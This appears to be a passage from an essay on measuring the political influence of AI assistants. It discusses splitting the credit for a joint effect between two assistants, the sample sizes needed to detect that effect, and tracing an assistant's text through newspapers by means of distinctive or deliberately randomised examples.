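A's lean adds three points when B leans too, but only two when B is neutral. This could happen because some people check one assistant's answer against another's, as participants in *One Is Not Enough* did. They are reassured if both lean the same way, but may have doubts if only A leans. In a country where B leans, an experiment that changed only A would find an effect of three points. Crediting each assistant with three points would give six, one more than the actual total. Dividing the credit equally again gives each assistant 2.5 points.

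If the observations were independent, detecting that A's effect is one point larger when B also leans would take about 25 times as many of them as measuring A's average effect of 2.5 points. The experiment would also need either cooperation from both developers or an extension that worked on both assistants. If developers refused, the researcher would be left with the effect of one assistant while its rivals stay as they are, which is enough for a neutral-version baseline but not for dividing the joint effect.

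Content that only one model produces could help trace an assistant's influence through the press and other people's posts. The podcast study of "delve" used this approach in a period when one model dominated. Models now answer more alike, but they still have different habits. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 132 of the 750 answers offered several metaphors to choose from, and most of these came from five models.

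A developer could make such traces more reliable by planting them. When asked about housing policy, A could illustrate the same point with one of two accurate but little-known examples, chosen at random for each region. If the example used in one region later appeared more often in that region's newspapers, A would be the likely source, since random choice rules out most other explanations. The trace would disappear if a reporter rewrote the passage or had another assistant polish it, so a count of traces would understate how often newspapers used A's text. The count would also measure only the spread of that text, and researchers would still need surveys to find out whether it changed readers' minds.
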